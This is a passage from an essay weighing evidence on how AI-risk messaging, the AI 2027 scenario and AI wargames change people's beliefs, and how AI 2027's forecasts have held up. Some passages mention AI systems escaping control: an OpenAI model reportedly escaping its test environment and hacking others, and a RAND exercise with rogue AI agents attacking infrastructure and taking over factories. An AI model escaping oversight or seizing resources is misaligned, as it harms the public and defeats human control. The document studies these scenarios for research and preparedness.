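The evidence that the headlines made extinction seem more probable is weaker than it looks. The "capability" question asked how likely AI was to cause a harm "or be capable of causing" it, and Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that this wording may mix likelihood with impact. They later added a clearer question about the next ten years, but their article reports regression results for that question only for immediate harms. When they measured capability on a ten-point scale, the headlines' effect on answers about existential harm was no longer significant after correction.

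The dispute about distraction concerns institutions as well as individual readers. A review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), points out that these results leave open whether extinction warnings divert funding, expertise or regulators' attention. Even if each reader can worry about two things at once, newspapers have limited space and ministries have limited staff.

A message that makes people rate a danger higher won't necessarily make them act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers want to build a public movement for AI regulation, so they were looking for messages that would make people act rather than inform them.

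Trippenbach and colleagues also suggest two reasons AI 2027 might not move the public: people underestimate exponential growth, so the story's pace feels unrealistic, and nobody has personal experience of anything like an AI takeover. They base this on general psychological research, not on a study of the scenario's readers. A story that shows the growth month by month might even reduce the first problem, because readers don't have to extrapolate it themselves.

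A narrative may also work better if it starts from familiar problems. In July and August 2026, the consultancy Engagious ran focus groups in which conservative and liberal men and women recorded their reactions to messages about AI. According to its report, *AI message testing August 2026* (2026), a compelling case for safety rules began with current problems such as lost jobs and harm to children. It then moved to an OpenAI model that had escaped its isolated test environment and hacked others, and only then to future catastrophes. Focus groups can identify messages worth testing, but they are too small to show how the public would respond.

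### A date without a story

In *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), Menon and Zhang tested the effect of a predicted date on its own. In March 2024, they randomly divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, with a different date for each group. The control group received no date. The nearest date was about two years away, as 2027 was when AI 2027 was published.

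Taken together, the three groups given dates worried more about technological unemployment than the control group and expected automation somewhat sooner. But they were no more likely to support a universal basic income, limits on automation or more money for retraining. Similarly, the As-If Machine experiment on science funding made the issue feel much closer but did not clearly change policy views.

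A nearer forecast date didn't make people more worried about losing jobs to AI. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), only the people who read the 2060 date were significantly more worried than the control group. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* adds that the 2060 date produced more worry than the 2026 one, and that the question was about job losses within the next decade. This is strange, because a forecast for 2060 gives people little reason to worry about their jobs before 2034.

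The safer conclusion is that the date made little difference. The results don't show that distant dates frighten people more, because one group can differ significantly from the control group, and another not, without the two differing significantly from each other.

Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more believable, though they didn't test how credible people found the forecasts. If they are right, putting 2027 in a scenario's title could make people doubt it before they start reading. The scenario might then overcome that doubt by explaining how each step leads to the next. After more than two years of rapid progress in AI, Americans might also find a near date easier to believe now than they did in March 2024.

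### An evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, MIRI president Nate Soares spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He made his case for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that language models may understand human values better because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes. The event took about as long as a quick reading of AI 2027, but it consisted mostly of argument.

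Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience before and after the event. They asked how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power if AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded, and people chose one of seven probability ranges. Of about 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their average estimate, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median answer moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, although 61% of people didn't change their answer.

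| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The pattern fits the information account. The drop among experts is much less informative because it comes from only two people.

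However, Kestin and Soares asked the familiarity question only after the event, so the talk itself may have affected the answers. People who were surprised by the talk may have realised how little they had known and answered "a little", while people who heard nothing persuasive may have felt that they already knew it all. That could produce some of the pattern even if both groups had arrived with the same knowledge. Asking the question before the event would have avoided this problem.

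The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. AI researchers who answered a similar question about extinction in 2023 gave an average probability of 16.2%, about a third of the audience's starting figure, though their question didn't assume that companies would be unimpeded. A more sceptical audience might have changed its views less because it distrusted the speaker, or more because its lower starting estimates left more room for an increase.

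Kestin and Soares had no comparison group, a weakness that is also common in surveys of wargame players. They acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to give the answer the speaker wanted, even anonymously. People also became more confident in their estimates, especially people who had known little about the subject, whose confidence rose by 0.8 on a five-point scale. Kestin and Soares think this shows that beliefs really changed. But a newcomer who has spent an hour hearing mainly from one side could easily become more confident than she should be.

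Earlier surveys of news coverage had the same weaknesses. For *AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning nonprofit, showed each of seven news items to 50 Americans in April 2023. Among those who read an article by Yudkowsky in *Time*, the average estimate of the chance of extinction rose by 11 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven. The Observatory also asked people to name three possible causes of human extinction before and after reading. Many added AI to their lists, but they could have done so just because they remembered the article.

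The answers people gave before reading are more useful. About 7% named AI in December 2022 and 12% in April 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. The figure was 24% in a later survey of 300 people, reported in Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*.

### A randomised test of a whole scenario

By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a randomised test of AI 2027 or of any other full-length AI scenario. The closest is an experiment by Field (2025), reported in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, which randomly assigned 111 AI researchers, engineers and graduate students to read one of four short passages. One was from *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay about the near future of AI, which Field chose as a vivid and emotional scenario. Two were warnings by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and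 Bill Joy, and the fourth was a *Wired* article that didn't mention extinction.

Participants rated nine statements, such as "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated", before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but not significantly, and the scenario had no detectable advantage over the *Wired* article. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing. One participant complained that the text they read offered no evidence, "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events."

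This doesn't show that scenarios fail to move experts. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per passage if the groups were equal. With groups this small, a comparison of final answers would reliably detect only effects of about 0.85 SD or more, which is more than twice the usual effect of a story. The passages also took less than five minutes to read. Most of the participants were experts in AI but not in its risks. In Field's survey, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. A scenario could still have taught them a lot, so testing them can't separate the effect of imagining the events from the effect of learning new information.

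*Conflict scenarios may increase cooperation estimates* describes an even smaller experiment, in which 42 members of a LessWrong chat group estimated how likely the United States and China were to cooperate on AI. About half first imagined being the American president during a crisis over a Chinese breakthrough. With about 20 people in each group, even a large difference could be due to chance.

A better test would need at least four groups, each reading for about the same length of time.

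| Group | What people read |
|---|---|
| Full scenario | AI 2027 with its charts, footnotes and supporting arguments |
| Story only | The same scenes without the charts, probabilities and arguments |
| Plain report | Every claim, date, probability and argument in the full scenario, but no scenes or characters |
| Control | A report of the same length on an unrelated subject |

Comparing the full scenario with the plain report would show what the storytelling adds when the information is the same. Comparing the full scenario with the story alone would show what the evidence adds, and comparing the plain report with the control would show the effect of the information without a story.

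*Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations in which an AI argues people out of conspiracy theories, removing one element at a time. Telling the AI to provide facts without trying to persuade made no detectable difference, and belief still fell by about 12 points. Without facts, belief fell by about 7 points less than in the original version.

Writing the plain report would be the hardest part, because it would have to include everything a reader could learn from the plot, such as why a committee might keep using Agent-4. People who hadn't written either version could list the claims in both, and a pilot group could take a quiz to check that readers learn the same things from each. The report also couldn't be a short summary, because length may affect the results. *The Promise of AI-Generated Video Designs for Survey Experiments in International Relations* (2026) describes an experiment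 in which long texts changed policy preferences more than a short vignette did, and an AI-generated video changed them no more than plain long text did.

Many people would probably stop reading the plain report, and those who finished it would be unusually interested in AI. If only the finishers were compared, the groups would no longer be alike. Researchers could pay people to finish, spread the reading over several days and collect final answers from everyone, including those who stopped early.

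The researchers should ask about prior knowledge, probabilities, closeness, concern and policy a week before the reading, and again immediately afterwards and a month later. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) describes a simpler design, with randomly assigned briefing packets about AI risk and surveys before and after. To measure action, the researchers could give each participant a small bonus to keep or donate.

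After the first set of answers, they could also correct a misunderstanding. In each group that had read about AI 2027's dates, they would remind half the readers that the authors' median forecasts were later than 2027. If the information account is right, people who had expected AI catastrophe by 2027 should become less worried about the near future, whichever version they had read. If readers of the full scenario stayed more worried than readers of the plain report, even though both understood the correction, that would be evidence for a lasting effect of imagined experience.

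To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, an experiment needs about 15.7/d² people per group. An effect of 0.36 SD, like the one on closeness in the As-If Machine experiments, would take about 120 per group. An effect of 0.15 SD, closer to the smaller effects on policy views, would take about 700 per group, or 2,800 for four groups. Paying those 2,800 people $12 an hour to read for an hour and a half would cost about $50,000.

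AI safety researchers should form a separate sample. The experiment should also include a second scenario, such as the Centre for Future Generations' story of a plateau in AI progress. If a well-told plateau story made its readers expect a plateau as strongly as AI 2027 made its readers expect a takeover, the storytelling would be making both futures seem more likely, and at least one group would have moved in the wrong direction.

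## What AI wargames and tabletop exercises teach

If the imagined-experience account is right, players of an AI wargame should change more than readers of a scenario do, because players spend hours in the scenario and make the decisions themselves. But nearly all the published evidence comes from the people who designed and ran the games, and it covers what players did during the games much more than what they believed afterwards.

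### How a game of Intelligence Rising runs

Intelligence Rising began after Shahar Avin, a researcher at Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI in Oxford in 2017. The role-play "did not end well", according to CSER's introduction to the game, *Intelligence Rising*. For the next two years, players could take almost any role and try anything they could think of. In *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play*, Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox (2019) describe more than 30 early events with between 3 and 70 participants. They asked players to be realistic but not too cautious, so that about one action in ten would be something the player considered only 10% likely.

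The later version has more rules. Four teams, usually of two or three people, play the American and Chinese governments, an American technology company (Alphabet or Microsoft) and a Chinese one (Tencent or Baidu). A game takes about four hours and has four to six rounds of roughly half an hour, each covering two years of the story.

In each round, the teams bargain with one another and then each choose two actions without knowing the others' choices. According to the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, at least one action must be public. Teams have a budget and three kinds of power: hard power for military action, soft power for persuasion and lawmaking, and cyber power for hacking and defending against hackers. For example, the Chinese government might secretly hack Alphabet to copy its research while the American government publicly offers more visas to AI researchers.

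Each team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a "technology tree", a chart where earlier technologies unlock later ones. A general language model can lead to a product that increases the team's budget or an automated propaganda tool that increases its soft power. New technologies also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

The facilitator then decides what happens by using six-sided dice, on which a 5 or a 6 is a success. A team that rolls three dice and needs only one success has about a 70% chance. Since players can attempt almost anything, the facilitator also has to judge how difficult each action is. For example, when the American government tries to nationalise a company, the facilitator may require an extra roll to represent opposition in Congress. The facilitator narrates the results and updates a score for global stability, which starts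 at 7 out of 10.

A team wins if one of its powers stays at least three points above everyone else's for a full round, or if it safely develops AGI or a comparably powerful set of AI services. Everybody loses if stability falls to zero or if anyone develops such a system without enough safety work. Even after careful preparation, a dice roll typically determines the outcome. In the debrief, the facilitator reveals what happened in secret, and players discuss what surprised them and which rulings they disagreed with. Avin and colleagues also use the debrief to stress that the game's pace of technological progress is deliberately fast.

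### What happened in 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total. Its evidence is the experience of three senior facilitators, Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and James Fox, who also helped design the game and write the article. A fourth author, Alexander Saeri, who had run none of the games, organised their review. He gave the facilitators the notes they had made after their own games. Each separately listed lessons for policymakers, recurring patterns and changes in their own views, and then they met to group what they had listed.

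The facilitators filled in a documentation form for only 17 of the 43 games. For the others, they relied on memory and sometimes on a report for the client. As a result, the article usually describes a pattern as happening "often" or "in a few games" without giving a count.

The most common pattern was a race between technology companies, which almost always happened when research was public. The companies told governments that safety was important but often neglected it themselves until the end. Each company also tended to form a bloc with its own government. Hacking was frequent and often decisive late in the game, when a team might find that a rival had stolen the system it had spent hours developing.

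Governments mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. Some government players were still working on misinformation when companies were close to automating a large share of jobs. If one bloc seemed about to develop the most advanced AI in the game, the other sometimes attacked to stop it. In around a third of the most recent games, China invaded Taiwan to take control of its chip factories, which slowed AI progress but didn't stop it. In the few games where players agreed to slow down or develop AI jointly, at least one of them usually defected.

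No team delayed deploying its most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Players did sometimes pause development before anyone reached AGI, and the facilitators say this often prevented a catastrophe. Apparently players found it easier to stop before they had a powerful system than to leave a finished one unused.

### What the rules and the players put in

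Playing a game 43 times averages out the effects of lucky dice rolls and unusual players, but not the effects that the rules build into every game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues disclose many of these rules, and comparing them with the patterns across games shows how much the designers decided in advance.

| Pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What players still decided |
|---|---|---|
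| Companies race | Safely developing the most advanced AI wins, and teams must assign all their AI researchers every round | How much research to devote to safety |
| Governments fall behind | Companies' progress creates new problems unless governments act early | When to act and what to try |
| China nationalises companies more easily | American attempts face extra dice rolls | Whether to try at all |
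| Elections disrupt American policy | An election takes place every second round | How the new president behaves |
| Endings with several advanced AIs go badly | Each team rolls separately for safety, and one failure spoils the ending | Whether to combine their projects |

The last rule has a large effect. Suppose each team's AI has a 70% chance of being safe. The story then has a 70% chance of ending well if one team deploys, 49% (0.7 × 0.7) if two do, and 34% if three do. The rule assumes that a single unsafe system is enough to ruin the future. That may be correct, but the games can't be evidence for it, because the designers built it into them.

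Some patterns came more from the players. The facilitators introduced the Chinese government and the Chinese company as separate teams, and nobody told them to act as one, but they spent most of their turns planning together. The facilitators also found that the Chinese team generally took safety at least as seriously as the American government did, and often behaved more predictably. However, most of the players came from Europe and the United States, so these patterns mainly show how Westerners imagine China. The players were more comfortable in Western roles than Chinese ones, and the facilitators doubt that a player's confidence is a good guide to accuracy.

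The players were also unusually interested in AI. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI risk. So it isn't surprising that at least one team championed AI safety in almost every game.

The rules and the players can both shape how American elections affect a game. A change from a Democratic to a Republican president usually disrupted earlier agreements, and Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) quotes Gruetzemacher as saying that the race is "very sensitive to changes of power in the United States". But he and his colleagues report that even American players were bad at switching quickly between playing presidents of different parties, so some of the disruption may have come from players exaggerating the change.

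The choice of teams matters too. In early games, the facilitators tried other actors and found that those without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had little effect on the outcome. So the standard game has no team for courts, trade unions or voters, and start-ups appear only as outside shocks. Adding those teams might give the public more influence or confirm that it has little, but the standard game can't show which.

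The players' refusal to delay deployment is one of the more informative results, because the rules didn't force anyone to deploy and many players arrived already worried about safety. Still, players who have spent four hours developing an AI probably want to see what it does, and nobody dies if they are wrong. They also know when the game is about to end, so a government that breaks a treaty in the last round faces no later consequences, whereas a real government would normally have to deal with its rivals the following year. This difference matters less if a country expects advanced AI to give it a permanent advantage, because it may then believe that the real contest has a last round too.

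### How the facilitators changed their minds

The facilitators, Gruetzemacher and colleagues, already knew the research on AI risk when the games began, so they are a rare example of experts exposed to the same kind of scenario repeatedly. They say their fear of a direct military conflict over AI has grown significantly. They have also become more accepting of China "winning" a race, especially under an agreement that guarantees the autonomy of Western states, because they consider that outcome far better than a global catastrophe. They now think that giving companies and governments more information won't be enough unless incentives also change.

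The facilitators describe part of the change as emotional. Running the games made the uncertainty "more visceral", and they move back and forth between pessimism and optimism. That fits the imagined-experience account, but they also learned how people behave under pressure by watching several hundred of them make decisions. The same period included the release of ChatGPT and four years of rapid progress in AI, so nobody can say how much of the change came from the games.

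These lessons are also somewhat circular. If a designer writes rules that make races dangerous, runs 20 games and becomes more worried about races, part of the new worry may come from the assumption she built into the rules. A facilitator can guard against this by asking which decisions would have surprised her before the first game. The refusal to delay might qualify, but falling global stability wouldn't.

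In 2019 the designers made AI progress in the game faster than their own median estimates, mainly to get players to consider the possibility. By 2024 they thought this faster timeline had been "surprisingly more accurate". The accuracy came from the game's technology tree, not from anything the players did, and it mostly shows that the designers' median estimates had been too slow.

### A crisis in two turns

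RAND's exercises are shorter, and Rich Girven, who works on its "Infinite Potential" series, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". Each exercise in the series puts 10 to 16 people in a room for two hours and presents a crisis in two turns, the second usually worse. The players typically act as members of the committee that advises the American president on national security, and a facilitator plays the National Security Advisor. Girven reports 52 runs of nine scenarios in a year. According to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*, the total number of runs has since reached the hundreds.

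*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of the same crisis. In the first turn, attacks on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States have killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the government doesn't know who is responsible. A week later in the story, players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attacks. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories.

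The players' recommendations depended on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to deter further moves around Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work with China quickly to lock down networks. The government couldn't easily do both, so players asked for a way to identify an attacker fast. They also looked for measures that made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating infected data centres.

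The designers deliberately withheld the attacker's identity, so the demand for attribution is not an independent discovery. Notetakers also listened specifically for capabilities and plans that players wanted, so every run was likely to produce a list of them. But the designers hadn't settled in advance which options would conflict. Planners can use this finding about conflicts even if they don't believe an AI will ever take over a factory, because the same conflict would arise after any serious cyberattack with an unknown source.

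Not all the players were people who would handle such a crisis. Of the 50 participants in the four runs, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

The choice of players affects an exercise's results because people bring their opinions with them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of an exercise in which China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year, and an American company then says it has already done so. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American progress or slow China's. Players who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with Beijing. Both groups had heard the same briefings, so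 a RAND team could change the typical recommendation just by inviting different players.

More runs with more kinds of people reduce this problem. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Here too the scenario suggested the answer, though early warning of a pandemic would be useful whether or not AI was involved.

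*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three sessions in which RAND Europe used the same method with senior officials. The sessions took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet ministers. In the scenario, criminals are launching large-scale cyberattacks with FlowGPT, a fictional AI model that the players' own government has backed and funded. The government has some influence over FlowGPT's developer, but that influence stops mattering in the second turn because a rival releases an equally capable model that has few safeguards and that anyone can download and run.

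The officials spent time arguing about whether they faced a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for declaring one. They could not assess the model independently and had to rely on its developer, and acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. They also lacked an up-to-date picture of how exposed their infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. These results are more persuasive than most because officials can check them against their own ministries, for example by finding out whether their ministry has a threshold for declaring an AI emergency.

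### What the players learn

These findings are about preparedness, and they are what the organisers learn. An exercise can show organisers that a government has no plan without changing any of the players, and it can leave a player shaken without teaching the organisers anything new.

In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran a simulation in Washington about a possible loss of control at an AI company. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) quotes an attendee who concluded, "There is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". He may be right, but an invented crisis could show him only that nobody in the room produced a plan. To find out whether one exists, he would have to ask the agencies.

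Gruetzemacher and colleagues think Intelligence Rising can greatly change players' beliefs and makes it easier to discuss ideas that might seem too speculative at work. They say many players come to see that their good intentions can fail when other people want something else, and that playing a rival gives players a better sense of that rival's motives. The facilitators present these as impressions from talking to players during and just after the games. They would naturally remember the most enthusiastic conversations, and a player who learned nothing had little reason to say so.

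Better data should exist, since CSER says that the team surveys players before and after the game and that publications based on the results will appear "shortly". In the 2025 article, the team also promises a separate study using surveys and interviews, but it did not appear to have published that study by early December 2026.

The game's purpose will affect how to interpret its results when they come. The first of the three aims CSER lists is to make radically transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible". Gruetzemacher told Axios that he would like to bring the game to members of the Trump administration to help them realise that developing AI responsibly requires some coordination. If players find dangerous AI more plausible afterwards, the game will have done what its designers wanted, but the players may not be better informed. A survey could test that separately with factual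 questions, such as how many companies can afford to train the largest models.

Climate games offer some guide to what an evaluation of AI exercises might find. *Combining role-play with interactive simulation to motivate informed climate action* (Rooney-Varga, Sterman and colleagues, 2018) studied World Climate, a role-play exercise that uses an interactive computer simulation. *ClimarisQ* (Faranda, Taligrot and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results as increases in knowledge and in the intention to act. Either the role-play or the simulation could explain the rise in intentions.

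World Climate has an advantage over any AI game because its computer model rests on a well-developed science of how emissions affect temperature, so what players learn from it is probably true. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI race would unfold, and AI games have to rely on a facilitator's judgement instead.

Faranda and colleagues evaluated their own climate game, ClimarisQ, in which the player makes policy decisions and tries not to exhaust the environment, public money or popularity. Many of the 77 questionnaire respondents said they had learned no new facts, though several of these thought the game had helped them appreciate how hard the trade-offs are. Most respondents said the game hadn't substantially changed their everyday lives.

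That looks like what the imagined-experience account predicts for people who already know a subject. But Faranda and colleagues note that they measured only perceived learning. They had no pre-game survey or comparison group, and the volunteers who answered were mostly well educated and already interested in climate change. Gregory Currie warns that feeling you have learned something from a novel isn't evidence that you have, and the same applies to games.

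### What a game can validly show

The best-known statement of the problem comes from military gaming. Rubel (2006) writes in *The Epistemology of War Gaming* that wargames can produce both valid knowledge and "valid-looking garbage". He thinks users can learn to tell the two apart, but that gaming will have to become a profession before its results reliably deserve the confidence people already place in them. He also regards wargaming as inherently a method of research, however people apply it. This matters for a teaching game like Intelligence Rising, because its players leave with conclusions about the world whether or not the designers meant to do research.

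Even the strongest defenders of wargames take the danger seriously. *Wargame Pathologies* (2004), from CNA, the research organisation where Perla and McGrady worked, came out of a long discussion with the Naval War College about how professional games fail. Rubel wrote one of its appendices.

Defenders of AI games mostly make modest claims. *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Avin, 2024) says that no tool can reliably predict the future of AI, but that role-plays and similar methods can widen the range of futures people consider. Avin and colleagues think role-plays are most useful when the outcome depends on several parties reacting to each other and nobody has a full list of the available choices. An AI race meets both conditions. One expert working alone would struggle to think through how four organisations would respond to each other over ten years.

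There is also some evidence that role-play can predict decisions. Avin and colleagues cite work by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who asked people to forecast what the parties to various conflicts would decide. Both experts and novices did very badly when they only imagined themselves in the parties' place. Groups that took on the roles and interacted with each other came much closer to the real decisions. This is the best argument for taking players' behaviour in AI games seriously. But researchers could check those forecasts against decisions the real parties had made. No country has yet had to decide whether to attack a rival that is about to deploy a far more capable AI than its own, so nobody can check whether players get that decision right.

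Some claims drawn from wargames need more evidence than others. In one run of RAND's robot scenario, players noticed that an AI spread through the world's networks would probably have compromised the communications they were planning to use against it. One run is enough to show this flaw in the plan, because anybody can follow the reasoning without trusting the dice, the facilitator or the players. A claim that China will probably invade Taiwan during an AI race needs far more support, because the share of games in which it happened is only as reliable as the rules for military power and the players' understanding of the Chinese government.

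### Turning a game into an experiment

Comparing versions of a game can show how a rule or role affects it. An article published by CIMSEC, a maritime security organisation, suggests that several games with the same rules could reveal how factors relate, but notes that staging enough of them is hard. To turn such a series into an experiment, the organisers would change a single feature and randomly assign groups to the versions.

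In a 1961 experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, which Avin and colleagues describe, people given the same data made significantly different forecasts depending on the role they were acting out. In a later study by Babcock and colleagues, role-players interpreted the same briefing differently depending on their assigned role. Players of the same AI wargame may therefore learn different lessons from it, since someone who plays an AI company may leave with the company's view of the evidence and someone who plays the Chinese government may leave with another.

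Intelligence Rising could test this without running extra games. The facilitator could assign roles at random, and the researchers could use the surveys they already collect to compare how much the players in each role changed. They would have to compare players within the same game, because those players experienced the same story.

Testing a rule takes more work. To find out whether the victory conditions cause the race, facilitators could run half their games under the present rules and half under a version that rewards every team for high global stability. Each game would count as one result, however many people played, because players in the same game influence each other. If 80% of games ended in a race under the present rules and 50% did under the new ones, the facilitators would need about 40 games of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance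 threshold. That is almost twice as many games as the three of them ran in four years.

RAND's two-hour exercises are better suited to this. Smith and colleagues plan to give some future groups a version of the crisis in which players can identify an attacker quickly or infrastructure is better protected. If they assigned groups to versions at random and kept everything else the same, they could measure how often identifying the attacker quickly leads players to cooperate with China. They would have to stop making small improvements to the scenario between runs, which they did during the first four.

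The same approach would show how a game affects its players. Many groups that book Intelligence Rising are university classes or training courses, so an organiser could randomly choose half the students to play this week and half to play next week, and survey everyone in between. The students still waiting to play would be the comparison group that most evaluations lack. A third group could read a detailed account of a finished game, including every event and explanation the players received. If the players changed more than the readers, the difference would have to come from playing, since both groups had the same facts.

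## How the forecasts inside AI 2027 have held up

A scenario can inform its readers only if its claims are true. By December 2026 the first twenty months of AI 2027's story had passed, so readers can check that part against events. They can check Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, *What 2026 Looks Like*, over a longer period.

### The 2021 story

Kokotajlo wrote an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it got many things wrong but was surprisingly successful overall. It correctly predicted models that write out their reasoning before answering, training runs costing $100 million, and sweeping controls on the export of AI chips. Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that someone who missed the publication date could take it for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history".

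*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) marks 35 predictions from the first three years of the story.

| Year | Correct | Partly correct or ambiguous | Wrong | Share fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 78% |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 50% |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 | 44% |
| Total | 19 | 9 | 7 | 54% |

The evaluation lists totals of 8 and 6 for the middle columns, but its yearly counts add up to 9 and 7. Kokotajlo came close on how much computing power the largest training run of 2024 would use. He wrongly predicted that excitement about AI would start to fade that year and that many new factories would ease the chip shortage.

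These marks are rough. The evaluator spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Eli Lifland, one of Kokotajlo's co-authors. Still, getting half of such specific claims right is impressive, since most could have been wrong in many ways.

Nardo points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* (2026) that Kokotajlo predicted technology better than society. He foresaw chatbots developing into agents, but he expected a big surge in AI propaganda and an internet split into ideological camps. There was less propaganda than he feared, and the split never happened. The chip controls are an exception, a political decision that he predicted correctly.

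### How the authors measure the pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimates how fast real events are moving compared with the scenario, because simply marking a prediction wrong when it comes true four months late loses information. A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that progress is half as fast as in the scenario.

OpenAI's market value shows how this works. It was $300 billion when AI 2027 came out at the start of April 2025. In the scenario, AI companies reach $500 billion in June 2025, but OpenAI got there in October. Counting to the end of each month, that is three months in the scenario and seven in reality, which gives a multiplier of 3/7, or 0.43. One of the scenario's authors gave a figure of 44% in a comment on the blog Second Thoughts. Counting to the beginning of each month gives 2/6, or 0.33, because a few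 weeks make a large difference over such a short period. The author added in the same comment that the valuation later caught up and was about on trend.

Lifland and Kokotajlo, who were grading their own work, then had to combine 15 such results. Seven concerned computing power, so to keep these from dominating, they grouped the predictions into categories and combined the category results. Depending on the details, this gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace, which they summarised as roughly 65%. This was less flattering than a plain average of the 15, which would have given 75%, or the median, which was 84%.

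The multiplier also gives a new forecast. In AI 2027, AI progresses from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, this would happen 32 to 51 months after publication, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved this range to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow.

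In July 2026 they added a note that preliminary analysis of newer data put the pace at about 75%. The following month, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) gave a range of 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Part of the rise may reflect a change in what they counted. The net effect of that change is unclear, because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, which included a bad miss, but also the computing predictions for late 2025, and computing had mostly been on schedule.

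### Hits and misses

| Subject | In AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's lead over American rivals, late 2025 | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Gap between the best American and Chinese models, mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |
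| China brings its AI projects together | Mid-2026 | Its companies were still competing in December 2026 |
| Leading company can withstand major criminal hackers and disloyal staff | Mid-2026 | Probably not, in the authors' view in August |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether an AI can fix real faults in software. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72%, but it rose only 2.5. Respondents to a survey that Lifland and Kokotajlo cite were also too optimistic, expecting 88% by the end of 2025, when the result was 81%. The same respondents underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half, whereas AI 2027's forecast of OpenAI's revenue was only slightly too low. The scenario was therefore a better guide to how fast the business would grow than to scores on this test.

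Most of AI 2027's qualitative predictions were on track. The story has AI assistants that can order a meal but struggle to attract users, and coding agents that make substantial changes on their own. Lifland and Kokotajlo judged both broadly correct. Some of the correct predictions deserve little credit, such as the passage on how companies train a model to follow a written specification. They write in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that it was already true when they published it and that "this was an easy one".

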